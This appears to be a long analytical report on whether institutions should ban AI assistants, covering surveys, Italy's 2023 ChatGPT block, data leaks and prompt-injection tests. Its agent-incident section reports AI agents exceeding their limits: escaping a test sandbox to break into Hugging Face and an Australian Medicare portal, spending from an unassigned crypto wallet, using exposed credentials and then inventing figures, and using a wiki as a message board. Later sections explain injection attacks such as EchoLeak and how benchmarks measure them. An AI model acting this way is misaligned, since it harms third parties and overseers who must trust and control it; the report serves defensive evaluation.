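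The participants also judged eleven statements about how ChatGPT handles data. On average they got 36% right, with "unsure" counting as wrong, and 90% mistakenly believed that OpenAI's privacy policy guaranteed to anonymise personal information. People whose organisations had a policy scored slightly higher and used ChatGPT for a wider range of tasks. Nirschl and colleagues found that people who worried more about privacy used ChatGPT less in organisations without a policy, but found no such link where a policy existed.

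Nirschl and colleagues conclude that policies encourage more varied use. They may be right, but an organisation whose staff already use ChatGPT for many things also has more reason to write a policy. As they acknowledge, organisations with policies may also have been more alert to privacy risks to begin with. They advise against blocking ChatGPT completely because they think staff would switch to other tools. Their survey can't test this, because it included only people who used ChatGPT and so left out anyone who had obeyed a complete ban.

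The Australian interviews include one apparent success for a strict ban. Interviewees at 26 of the 27 organisations described shadow AI as common, and one put it at close to 80 or 90% of people. It often continued after the employer had supplied an approved assistant. The remaining organisation had seen no shadow AI and credited its early, comprehensive blocking of unapproved tools. But its managers might have seen none even if the block had failed, because staff could have moved to their own phones, where the employer can't monitor them. An interviewee elsewhere gave this as a reason not to ban, saying that on personal devices "we can't see it at all". An anonymous survey of staff at the organisation with the block would help to settle whether they had stopped using the tools.

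Employers can also look for AI use on their networks, but Canale and Soulis say this misses a lot of what agents do. Network monitoring shows an encrypted connection but not which program opened it, and it misses laptops used elsewhere and models that run entirely on the user's machine. Canale and Soulis therefore built a detector that runs on the laptop itself and tested it on 12 artificial agents and 9 ordinary programs. It found every agent in most of the repeated runs, but when an agent worked only now and then, about one scan in three caught it. The test shows that agents are hard to count, but it was run on a single computer, so it can't estimate how many there are.

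Nobody has measured well what share of AI use continues after a workplace ban. Canale and Soulis cite a model that predicts prohibition leaves almost as much risk as doing nothing new, but that result depends on the values the modelers chose.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Ten days earlier, OpenAI had discovered a fault that let some users see others' chat histories and personal information. The authority also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models. OpenAI blocked access from Italian internet addresses on 31 March. It restored the service on 28 April, after adding age checks and letting people object to training on their data, according to *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues,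 2023).

Italians lost ChatGPT suddenly, for reasons unrelated to their work, while people in France and Austria kept it. Economists call this a natural experiment because it separated similar people into two groups, much as a researcher might have done.

The usual way to measure the effect of a block is to compare changes in a place that has it with changes in a place that doesn't. Suppose the share of programmers who are active on a given day rises from 20% to 21% in Italy after the block, and from 20% to 23% in France. Italy's share has risen by two percentage points less than France's, so the estimated effect of the block is a fall of two points. This estimate is right only if Italy would otherwise have followed the same trend as France. That assumption is a concern here because the first week of the block was also the week before Easter.

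### Programmers' output

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, made this comparison for more than 8,000 GitHub users within three weeks of the block. Italian users who listed a company or other organisation became about 50% less likely to release software in the first two working days. Only about 2.4% of these users released anything on a typical day, so the drop was small in absolute terms. Broader measures of their activity did not change significantly, and releases soon recovered.

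A year later the same two economists replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which compared more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the block and the four after it. They found no significant change in overall output. Experienced programmers closed slightly fewer issues (reports of bugs or tasks to be done). Less experienced programmers became more productive. Their chance of producing something on a given day rose by about two percentage points, from a base of 23%, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes.

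Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving novices faulty code that took time to fix, although they accept that it may just have distracted them. The increase in novices' output is uncertain, because only one of the three measures of output remained even weakly significant after they corrected for testing many outcomes at once. The result on accepted changes still held. They also classed everyone who had joined GitHub since 2017 as less experienced, which would include experienced programmers who joined late.

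Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) came to nearly the opposite conclusion about novices in *Beyond Code*, finding that access to ChatGPT raised output most among less experienced programmers. They followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the four-week block, during it, and for four weeks afterwards. Losing ChatGPT reduced programmers' output by 6.4% and their use of new programming languages by 8.4%. When ChatGPT came back, they reviewed and discussed each other's work 9.6% more.

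The two studies probably disagree partly because they cover different lengths of time. In four days a programmer may only finish work that was nearly done, whereas four weeks include planning, testing and fixing. A longer study also leaves more time for something other than the ban to change in Italy. Both pairs of results are based on GitHub activity, which is a rough guide to how much useful software people wrote.

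For an institution considering a ban of several months, 6.4% is the more relevant figure. That average includes programmers who had never used ChatGPT, so those who relied on it presumably lost more. Because the results on novices conflict, managers can't yet predict which staff would lose most.

### Ways round the block

Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked for signs that Italians were evading the block, for example by using a VPN, which can make a user appear to be in another country. On the first working day of the block, Italian searches about VPNs were 52 points higher than the pattern in other EU countries predicted, on an index with a maximum of 100. Over the week they averaged about 21 points higher. People can also use Tor, a free network that hides where they are. The number of Italians entering Tor through its unlisted access points, which are harder to block, rose by about 9%, while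 ordinary Tor use barely changed.

Searches for VPNs show interest in evading the block, but neither they nor the Tor figures show how many people regained access to ChatGPT.

Stock market analysts provide better evidence on whether people at work stopped using AI. In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025) used measures that detect AI-written text and found that analysts in Italy used AI less during the block. Some Italians evidently evaded the block, but many did not. Analysts in Italy also issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies. In the 2023 version of the paper, they were about 11% less likely to issue a forecast for a given company in a given month. Comparing analysts of the same company is a strong design because news about the company reaches both groups. AI-text detectors often misjudge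 individual reports, but this should not create a false drop unless their error rate changed when the block began.

### Share prices

Bertomeu and colleagues (2023) also measured the block's effect on share prices. They sorted industries by how much of their work ChatGPT could do or assist with, and matched 228 Italian companies with 228 similar ones elsewhere in Europe. Shares of Italian companies in the most exposed industries, such as information and professional services, did about 9% worse during the block than expected from the comparison. Shares of smaller and younger Italian companies did about 7% worse than those of larger and older ones. The Italian stock market as a whole showed no significant reaction.

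Lost productivity can hardly explain a fall of 9%. A company priced at 15 times its yearly profit would lose less than 1% of its value if it earned nothing for a month. Investors may have expected a longer block, or stricter rules on AI in future. This would fit another 2023 finding, that the exposed companies' shares did not noticeably recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned. Something unrelated may also have hurt these companies that month. The abstract of the 2025 version focuses on analysts and trading and does not mention the 9%. The figure is not a reliable estimate of what a ban would cost an individual institution.

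### From a country to a workplace

Italy's block on ChatGPT was harder to evade than a workplace ban, but evading it carried less risk. Someone whose employer blocks ChatGPT can open it on their phone, but in Italy it was blocked on phones too. The authority's order bound OpenAI, not its users. An Italian using a VPN at home broke no employer's rule, while an employee who defies a workplace ban may risk their job. Evasion in Italy could therefore have been more or less common than in a typical office.

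The losses from the block are also an uncertain guide to what an institution would lose from a ban. The block lasted four weeks, people widely expected it to end, and programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. An institution that banned every assistant for a year would probably lose more, especially now that coding agents do work that ChatGPT could not do in 2023. If it banned one assistant but supplied another, it might lose very little.

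None of these studies measured whether less personal data leaked during the block, so they are evidence of a ban's drawbacks but not of its benefits to an institution. The end of the block is also weak evidence about ChatGPT's security, because OpenAI got the service restored by meeting legal demands about age and consent.

### How people react to precautions

A ban may also change the opinions of people outside the institution. In the earlier example, a cautious institution's ban should raise a council's estimate of the chance that a product is unsafe from 30% to only 36%. Experiments on mobile phones suggest that real people may react more strongly.

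In *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception* (2005), Wiedemann and Schütz describe two experiments on how people perceive the risks of electromagnetic fields from phones and their masts. Participants read about the possible health risks, and some also read about precautionary measures. Reading about the precautions tended to make participants see a greater risk and trust public health protection less.

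The participants may have been rational, because a precaution can reflect private information as well as a lack of evidence. But if people react to AI bans in the same way, the House's ban probably made Copilot seem more dangerous than the stated concern about unapproved cloud services could justify.

The comparison with phones is limited because people may fear radiation for their own health or their children's, whereas a leak at work mostly harms the employer and its clients. Many people have also used ChatGPT and can weigh a ban against their own experience.

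Nobody seems to have published a similar experiment on AI bans, although one would be easy to run. Researchers could give IT managers the same description of an assistant, then tell some of them, chosen at random, that a parliament had banned it and the rest that the parliament had banned it until a review was finished. Both groups would then estimate the chance of a serious leak, and the difference between their estimates would show whether giving the reason for a ban prevents overreaction.

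Italy's block of ChatGPT is one real example of how other institutions respond to a ban. Within four weeks, authorities in France, Spain and Germany had announced investigations, as Bertomeu and colleagues note. Italy's decision probably influenced them, but they began by gathering their own information rather than simply copying the block. Separate inquiries like these make an informational cascade less likely.

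## What recorded leaks and agent incidents show

The studies of Italy's block did not count leaks, so they can't show whether the fear of leaks behind most bans is justified. Recorded incidents are more direct evidence. Information has leaked from AI assistants, or bypassed their controls, in at least five ways, and a ban or a better contract would stop only some of them.

### How information has got out

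In spring 2023, engineers at Samsung uploaded internal source code and meeting recordings to ChatGPT. The company reported the leak in early April, and in early May it banned ChatGPT and similar tools from its devices and networks, according to Fortune. The leak happened because staff sent material to a company with no authority to hold it, as staff in Eindhoven did two years later, and not because ChatGPT malfunctioned. No rival is known to have obtained the code, but Samsung had no practical way to confirm that every copy was gone.

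Michael Weening, chief executive of the telecommunications company Calix, also banned ChatGPT in April, citing the Samsung leak. Anyone who already knew about the leak could learn nothing more about ChatGPT from his decision.

A fault in the supplier's software can expose data even if staff follow every rule. A fault in ChatGPT did so in March 2023, ten days before Italy's order. OpenAI explained that its servers kept a shared set of connections to a store of user information. If a server cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the answer stayed in the connection, and the next request on that connection could receive it. Usually this caused an error, but sometimes the leftover answer matched the type of data the new request expected, and one user saw another's data.

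A fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's chats, and possibly the first message of a new chat. For nine hours on 20 March, it may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers active at the time, including names, addresses and the last four digits of card numbers. OpenAI thought that very few people's details had actually reached a stranger, and it reported no fraud.

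DeepSeek's leak in January 2025 came from a more basic mistake, a database left open to the internet with no password. Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found it and reported that it held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys, and that anyone who found it could have taken full control of it. DeepSeek closed it promptly after Wiz got in touch. The logs went back to 6 January, but nobody outside DeepSeek knows how long the database was open or whether anyone else copied it.

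This incident should lower a city council's opinion of the supplier more than the ChatGPT fault does. OpenAI's problem began with a subtle bug in widely used free software, which a careful company could miss. Wiz found this database of customers' chats within minutes of starting to look, and it had no password, a mistake such a company would rarely make.

People have also published their own chats without quite meaning to. In 2025, ChatGPT users who created a link to a chat could tick a box that let search engines find it. That July, the magazine Fast Company found nearly 4,500 of these chats in Google's results, some about very personal matters. OpenAI soon removed the option and worked to get the chats out of search results, but it could not recall copies people had already made.

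The last route is an assistant that reads files it was not meant to read. In January 2026, Microsoft 365 Copilot was summarising emails that organisations had marked as confidential, although their settings were meant to prevent this. *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security* (Willing, 2026) dates the first detection to 21 January. Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards* attributes the problem to a code error. It affected users' sent and draft emails but not their inboxes, and a fix followed in February, as TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* noted.

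The known harm is small, because Copilot was mostly summarising emails for the people who had written them. But an organisation that marks an email this way wants to keep automated tools away from it, and for several weeks some customers wrongly believed they had done so. The fault was in the part of Copilot that searches a user's email. The US Senate approved a version that does not search email on its own, so its staff were presumably at less risk from this kind of error than House staff, who had the fuller product.

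### What an enterprise contract would have changed

Some of these five cases involved personal accounts. A business plan, which suppliers often present as the solution, would have helped in only two of the five.

| Case | Would an enterprise contract have prevented it? |
|---|---|
| Samsung's uploads | Probably, if Samsung had approved the product for source code and the engineers had used it |
| ChatGPT's mixed-up data | No, although keeping business customers on separate systems might have protected them |
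| DeepSeek's open database | No, although an agreement to keep no chats would have left less to expose |
| Chats in search results | Probably, if administrators had limited sharing to colleagues |
| Copilot and confidential emails | No, because the customers already had one |

Samsung could not have bought ChatGPT Enterprise at the time, since OpenAI launched it only in August 2023. Under an Enterprise contract, the same upload would have been ordinary use of an approved supplier. The code would still have been on OpenAI's servers, where a bug or an intruder might expose it. A contract can forbid a supplier to misuse data and make it pay for mistakes, but it can't remove bugs from the supplier's software.

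People's choices, ordinary software faults and an unprotected database caused the leaks in these five cases, not the language model itself. Wiz argued similarly after DeepSeek that the immediate risks come from the infrastructure around AI. Wiz sells protection for such infrastructure, but these cases support its argument. A council that tested only how a model answers questions would have missed all five problems. Attackers can exploit the model too, as researchers showed with EchoLeak, a 2025 attack on Copilot.

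### Whether a model repeats what staff tell it

Employers have also feared that a supplier will train its model on what staff type, and that the model will then repeat it to a stranger. For this to happen, the supplier must use the text in training, the model must memorise its wording, and someone else must enter a prompt that makes the model reproduce it. That person must then recognise the text as genuine, since models also generate plausible but fake documents.

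Language models memorise some of their training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated a large amount of text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They picked out 1,800 samples that looked memorised and confirmed that 604 contained passages copied from the training data. Some included people's names and contact details.

Two years later, Milad Nasr and colleagues extracted training data from ChatGPT. When they told it to repeat a single word forever, it sometimes stopped and produced training text. They spent about $200 on requests and recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages. Training ChatGPT to behave like a helpful assistant had hidden the memorised text from ordinary users without removing it.

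Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found in 2022 that when a passage appeared ten times in the training data, the models they studied produced it about 1,000 times as often as a passage that appeared once. If OpenAI had trained on Samsung's code, a file that one engineer uploaded once would probably have been very hard to extract. A standard contract that hundreds of employees paste in would be at greater risk, unless the supplier removed duplicates before training. Larger models also tend to memorise more, so the 2022 results may understate the risk with current models.

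These experiments mostly recovered text from public web pages. They show that models memorise text, but not that a model has ever passed one company's secrets to another. In the best-known workplace example, Amazon warned its staff about ChatGPT after seeing answers that resembled internal data, according to Fortune.

ChatGPT answers that resembled Amazon's internal material are weak evidence of a leak. The material may have resembled public documents, or ChatGPT may have guessed well. The timing also makes staff inputs an unlikely source, because Amazon gave the warning within about two months of ChatGPT's release, and the model had learned mainly from text written before late 2021. Nobody seems to have confirmed that a leak caused the similarity, or published a stronger case.

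It would be hard to recognise when a model had revealed a chat it was trained on, so the lack of a confirmed case doesn't prove that the risk is zero. But business subscriptions that exclude chats from training by default address this risk directly. A council with such a subscription has more reason to worry about stored chats, which a fault can expose word for word, than about a model reproducing them.

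### OpenAI's agents in other organisations' systems

One of the best-documented incidents of 2026 happened in July, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet, and turned off certain safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's technical report describes this as an unintended result of the models' attempts to solve the test.

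OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, as Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*. They also entered the systems of a customer of the technology company Modal Labs, and read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, that OpenAI stored for its own systems. Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also hacked real systems during tests before release.

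A month before the Hugging Face break-in, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending entered a web portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. The agent first failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. It then found a flaw in the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public files.

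OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information. The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the same in September while investigations continued (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). OpenAI's delay in reporting the breach did more to damage trust in the company. It had documented the breach by 12 August but told the government only on 10 September, in an email to an inbox for public tip-offs. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days later.

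Most of this activity came from models that customers could not buy. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes that intrusion mainly to a research model used only internally. The Medicare agent was also internal and lacked the safeguards that public models usually have. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) reports that the access to Australian websites happened during internal training and evaluation.

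But the other model in the Hugging Face break-in was a product, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was OpenAI's flagship before GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that during a test, another model in the Sol family made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. In its written reasoning, the model raised the question of permission, then treated the money as "effectively abandoned".

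### What the agent incidents mean for an office

A chatbot that can only answer questions can't break into a health portal, whatever model it uses. The incidents are therefore very weak evidence that the Senate's version of Copilot would do anything similar. They matter more for agents that can browse the web, run code or use passwords, and because of them some banks have already limited what their own agents can access.

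For an office, the Medicare case is more worrying than the larger attack on Hugging Face, because a council might well ask an assistant to research medical spending. The Hugging Face agents were doing a hacking test, which no council would ask for. In another case, a model answering a routine question about earnings in a California county used exposed login details without authorisation, still failed to find the figures, and made them up, as Forlini (2026) reported in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*. An employer whose agent did this would have a false figure in its report and might be held responsible for an intrusion into someone else's system.

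OpenAI states in its technical report that the guardrails in its products would have detected the Hugging Face incident as unsafe. This is somewhat reassuring, but detection helps only if someone acts on it. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents, and the on-call staff decided the test could continue. An employer that relies on such alerts needs to know who receives them and whether that person can stop the agent.

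Training may also have contributed to the behaviour. Sabin reports that OpenAI sometimes rewarded models in training after they used unintended methods to finish a task, which makes such methods more likely next time. Products trained the same way as these research models could learn to do the same. OpenAI says it has since improved how it grades behaviour in training, extended its monitoring and cut off live internet access during training and tests. These changes should help, but the evidence for them comes from OpenAI.

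The incidents do bear on ordinary chatbots in one respect. An organisation that uses ChatGPT stores its chats on OpenAI's servers, and in July OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. Sabin does not report that they reached customers' chats, but a council could still reasonably ask OpenAI how it separates customers' data from the systems where it tests its most capable models.

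### What incident records leave out

By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, the earliest from January. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI found or disclosed them months later. It found the Medicare breach by reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. The number of known incidents therefore depends partly on how hard a company has searched, and a company that had never searched would have none on record.

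Companies also choose what to publish. OpenAI's disclosure scheme is voluntary, so the company may withhold cases, and outsiders have sometimes reported an incident first. In September OpenAI committed to publishing a disclosure framework after its agents used a German wiki page as a message board. A rival that publishes nothing may look safer than OpenAI only because it is less open.

Leaks at ordinary employers are probably even less visible. European law usually requires an organisation to report a serious leak of personal data to a regulator, as Eindhoven did, but a firm that leaks its own source code often has no such duty and has good reason to keep quiet. Public records therefore probably understate leaks of trade secrets like Samsung's.

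News coverage is also uneven. Wiz examined DeepSeek because the company had suddenly become famous. If a little-known assistant had left the same database open, researchers and reporters might never have noticed, and a firm choosing between the two could wrongly prefer the little-known one.

Even a complete list of leaks would not give a leak rate, because nobody publishes how much work people do with each assistant. Suppose one product has 100 million users and ten known leaks, and another has 5 million users and two. The second has a fifth as many leaks but four times as many per user. To compare them fairly, a council would also need to know what people use each product for, since a leaked recipe matters less than a leaked contract.

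Incident databases can add errors of their own. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026) says the Copilot fault "led to privacy breaches". Copilot processed emails it should have ignored, but the news reports don't describe any stranger reading them. Counting entries in the database would give this fault the same weight as a leak to the whole internet.

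Incident records are still good evidence of what can go wrong, but an organisation can't use them to estimate how likely the next failure is. One well-documented case is enough to prove that a business product can ignore a confidentiality label, and the organisation can then check whether its own controls would catch that.

### Shadow AI and the cost of breaches

Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 IBM study that appears to supply the missing estimate of harm. In that study, the average breach cost $670,000 more at organisations where shadow AI was widespread, and one in five breached organisations had a breach involving shadow AI.

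The second figure covers only organisations that had already suffered a breach, so it does not mean that shadow AI has caused a breach at one organisation in five. Canale and Soulis state it correctly in their introduction, but later write that "one organisation in five suffered a breach due to shadow AI", which omits the restriction to breached organisations and treats shadow AI's involvement as the cause. To find out whether shadow AI makes breaches more likely, researchers would also need to know how common it is among organisations that had no breach.

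The $670,000 difference does not establish that shadow AI makes breaches more expensive either. Large organisations have more staff who might use unapproved tools and more records to lose. Suppose, for illustration, that a breach costs a large organisation $6 million and a small one $3 million, whether or not anyone uses AI. If 70% of the organisations with a lot of shadow AI are large, and half of the others are, the average costs are $5.1 million and $4.5 million, a $600,000 gap due entirely to size.

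Weak security could produce the same pattern, because an organisation that can't control which tools its staff use may also be slow to notice an intruder. An expensive investigation might also uncover more shadow AI than a cheap one. IBM sells security services, so it has a commercial interest in alarming figures, though that doesn't make them wrong. Better evidence would compare organisations of similar size, industry and security, or trace whether the data in each breach passed through an AI tool.

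Even if shadow AI caused the whole $670,000 difference, the figure would not clearly favour a ban. It concerns tools that employers had not approved, and a ban can push staff towards those tools. IBM's comparison does not measure how much unapproved use continues after a ban or how much riskier it is, so an employer could cite the figure to justify either blocking ChatGPT or buying everyone a licence.

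## What controlled tests show about prompt injection

Unlike incident records, controlled tests can give a failure rate, because researchers launch the attacks themselves and count both attempts and successes. Many of these tests concern prompt injection. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of security risks, still ranks prompt injection first among the risks to products built on language models.

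### Why injection is possible

A language model receives its input as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When a council officer asks an assistant to summarise an email, the software joins the supplier's standing instructions, the officer's request and the email into that sequence. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train the model to give less weight to instructions in the email. This training makes the model less likely to follow them, but nothing in the program stops the email's words from affecting what the model does next.

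Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, explains that models can't reliably judge an instruction by its origin, because everything "gets glued together into a sequence of tokens" (quoted in ArnoldIT's *The Three LLM Factors that Invite Cyberattacks*, 2025). Databases once had a similar weakness, which programmers largely fixed by sending commands and data separately, but language models have no such separation. Deleting instructions from the email wouldn't work, because ordinary emails are full of instructions the officer may need to see, such as "Please send the budget to the auditor by Friday."

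### What an attacker needs to steal data

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three things that together let an attacker use an agent to steal data: access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker could control, and a way to send information out. Without private data, the agent has nothing worth stealing. If it reads only trusted material, the attacker can't reach it, and if it can't send information out, the attacker can't receive the data. The rule covers only theft, and an agent that can delete files or make payments could do harm without sending data anywhere.

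In early 2025, a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send private information to an outsider. Researchers at Aim Labs found the flaw and named it EchoLeak. The recipient didn't have to click on anything. If Copilot retrieved the email while helping the recipient with something else, the email's text could lead it to put private information into a link to the attacker's server. Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* that the attack got past Microsoft's filter for detecting injections and its safeguard against outside links.

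Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft finished fixing it in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity, but nobody has found evidence that criminals used it, according to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction*. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers, so customers did not have to install anything.

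The report came out in the same month that the US House began testing the Copilot products it later bought. Although injection was not the House's stated reason for its ban, the ban had kept most staff's email away from a flaw that nobody had found yet. This is an argument for waiting before adopting a new product. Willison (2025) wrote in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that a dozen other products had already had similar flaws, so a council should expect more of them even after one is fixed.

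### How a test works

A typical test has four parts:

1. Researchers give an agent an ordinary task, such as summarising an inbox, in a simulated office with fake data.
2. They choose a goal for the attacker, such as getting the agent to forward a certain file.
3. They place an injected instruction in something the agent will read during the task.
4. They check whether the agent did what the attacker wanted, and repeat this with other tasks, goals and wordings.

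The attack success rate is the share of attempts that worked. Some reports instead give the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked, which is usually much higher. The attacks may be fixed, meaning the same list is used for every model, or adaptive, meaning the attacker sees what failed and tries something else.

AgentDojo, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, is a well-known fixed test. It combined 97 tasks, such as handling email and booking travel, with attacks to make 629 test cases. The attacks succeeded against the best agents of the time in fewer than 25% of cases, and adding a separate attack detector reduced the rate to 8%.

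*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants invented their own attacks. They made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3% of the time. Every model failed at least sometimes, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some attack strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several companies, so switching supplier would not have been a complete defence.

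Gray Swan, the security company behind the competition, has repeated it several times since late 2025, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The company has also started a three-week contest with large prizes for attacks on agents as companies sell them. The results should be more useful to buyers than tests of a model on its own.

### Success rates in 2026

Anthropic publishes unusually detailed figures. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the predecessor of Fable 5.2, reports five tests of the model. "Safeguards" here means extra protection against injection, mainly filters that inspect what the agent reads.

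| Test | Source of the attacks | Attempts per scenario | Attacker succeeds without safeguards | Attacker succeeds with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's benchmark | Fixed list from competitions | 15 | 1.0% of the time | Not reported |
| Web browsing | Attacks developed against an older Claude model | 10 | 10 of 110 scenarios | 0 of 110 |
| Controlling a computer screen | Program trained on the test scenarios | 200 | 2 of 14 scenarios | 2 of 14 |
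| Coding | Program trained on the test scenarios | 200 | 31 of 40 scenarios | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, same scenarios | Stronger version of that program | 200 | 38 of 40 scenarios | 36 of 40 |

An advertisement could truthfully give this model's failure rate as 0%, and a rival's advertisement could truthfully give the same model's rate as 90%. The last two rows differ only in the attacker. With safeguards, the stronger attacker succeeded in 12.8% of attempts, compared with 2.05% for the earlier one. Also with safeguards, Claude Opus 5 did better than Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker but worse against the stronger one.

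Anthropic regards the coding tests as deliberately harsh, because a real attacker doesn't know the target's exact set-up and risks detection with each attempt. That is a fair point about any single customer, but an attacker can subscribe to the same product and practise on it privately before targeting a council.

The figures also depend on which model answers. In the last test, Anthropic's filter for cybersecurity requests sent about 64% of the requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Every successful attack came through that model, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Fable 5.1 may still be vulnerable, since the filter may have diverted the most dangerous requests. A buyer should therefore ask for the attack success rate of the whole product, including any older model it falls back on.

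Models have improved in at least one setting. VentureBeat reported that when Claude Opus 4.6 controlled a screen in February 2026, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt. Within 200 attempts, they succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The last two percentages equal 11 and 8 out of 14, so Anthropic probably used a set of 14 scenarios then too. By September the figure for Fable 5.1 was 2 out of 14, though the attacking program may have changed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that this later model did at least as well as Opus 5 on every injection test.

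Comparisons between suppliers are harder. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 9.2% of the time against the best non-Anthropic model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others. Gray Swan ran the test, but Anthropic chose to publish the results, and it is unclear whether the rival models had extra safeguards. OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of injections placed in outside content (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). That is about one failure in 35, but it can't be compared with Anthropic's figures because the tests were different.

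Tests by other groups tend to find higher rates. *INFUSE* (2026) covers a wide range of models without added defences, including old and cheap ones such as GPT-4o mini. An AI judge counted 19.6% of its attacks as successful, while mechanical checks counted 15.4%. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* uses long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and PromptArmor says it is the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, but its tasks are closer to what a bank or council would ask an agent to do.

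### What a low rate means

An attack that rarely succeeds on one attempt can be likely to succeed at least once over many. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the probability that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The attacker therefore has about a 63% chance of at least one success.

Real attempts are not fully independent. In the first coding test, 9.26% of attempts without safeguards succeeded. If every attempt had the same chance of success, 200 attempts at each of the 40 scenarios would almost certainly have broken them all, but in nine scenarios every attempt failed. Attacks succeed easily on some tasks and fail every time on others. Assuming independence can therefore overstate the danger to one well-protected task, but a council has many tasks, and an attacker needs to find only one that is poorly protected.

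A test in which no injection succeeds doesn't prove that the success rate is zero. If the true rate were 1%, 300 independent trials would all fail with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So after 300 trials without a success, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials.

Fable 5.1's browsing test recorded no successful attacks in 1,100 attempts, which puts the upper limit on the attack success rate at about 0.3%. But those attempts came from only 110 scenarios. If the ten attempts in each scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the effective number of independent trials is closer to 110, and the limit rises to about 3%. Large collections of attacks can be misleading for the same reason. Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a larger collection may be one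 attack repeated many times.

### Why adaptive attackers weaken the bound

The calculation has a more serious weakness. It is valid only if future attacks resemble those in the test, as if both were random draws from the same collection. Attackers instead look for whatever the test missed and then use it repeatedly.

An outside firm that Anthropic had hired tested Claude Code's automatic safety check by running 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and recorded no successes, as Heaton (2026) recounts in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*. The upper limit on the true success rate is about 0.4% if all 720 runs count separately, or 4% if only the 72 scenarios do. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for the product, and it worked about 60 to 80% of the time on a small sample. Both results can be correct, because the firm tested its own list of attacks,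 which didn't include Rehberger's.

The same thing has happened to many published defences. In *The attacker moves second* (2025), Milad Nasr and colleagues tested 12 of them with adaptive attacks. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

More trials of the same kind don't help with this problem. A tester can learn more by paying skilled people to attack the actual product, letting them adapt their attacks, and reporting how much time and how many attempts they needed. The result still applies only to attackers of about that skill, and only until someone finds a better method.

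### What each defence guarantees

Suppliers train models to ignore injected instructions, and the falling rates suggest that this helps. But training doesn't guarantee that a model will resist an attack it wasn't trained on. It may even backfire. Zorz reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack.

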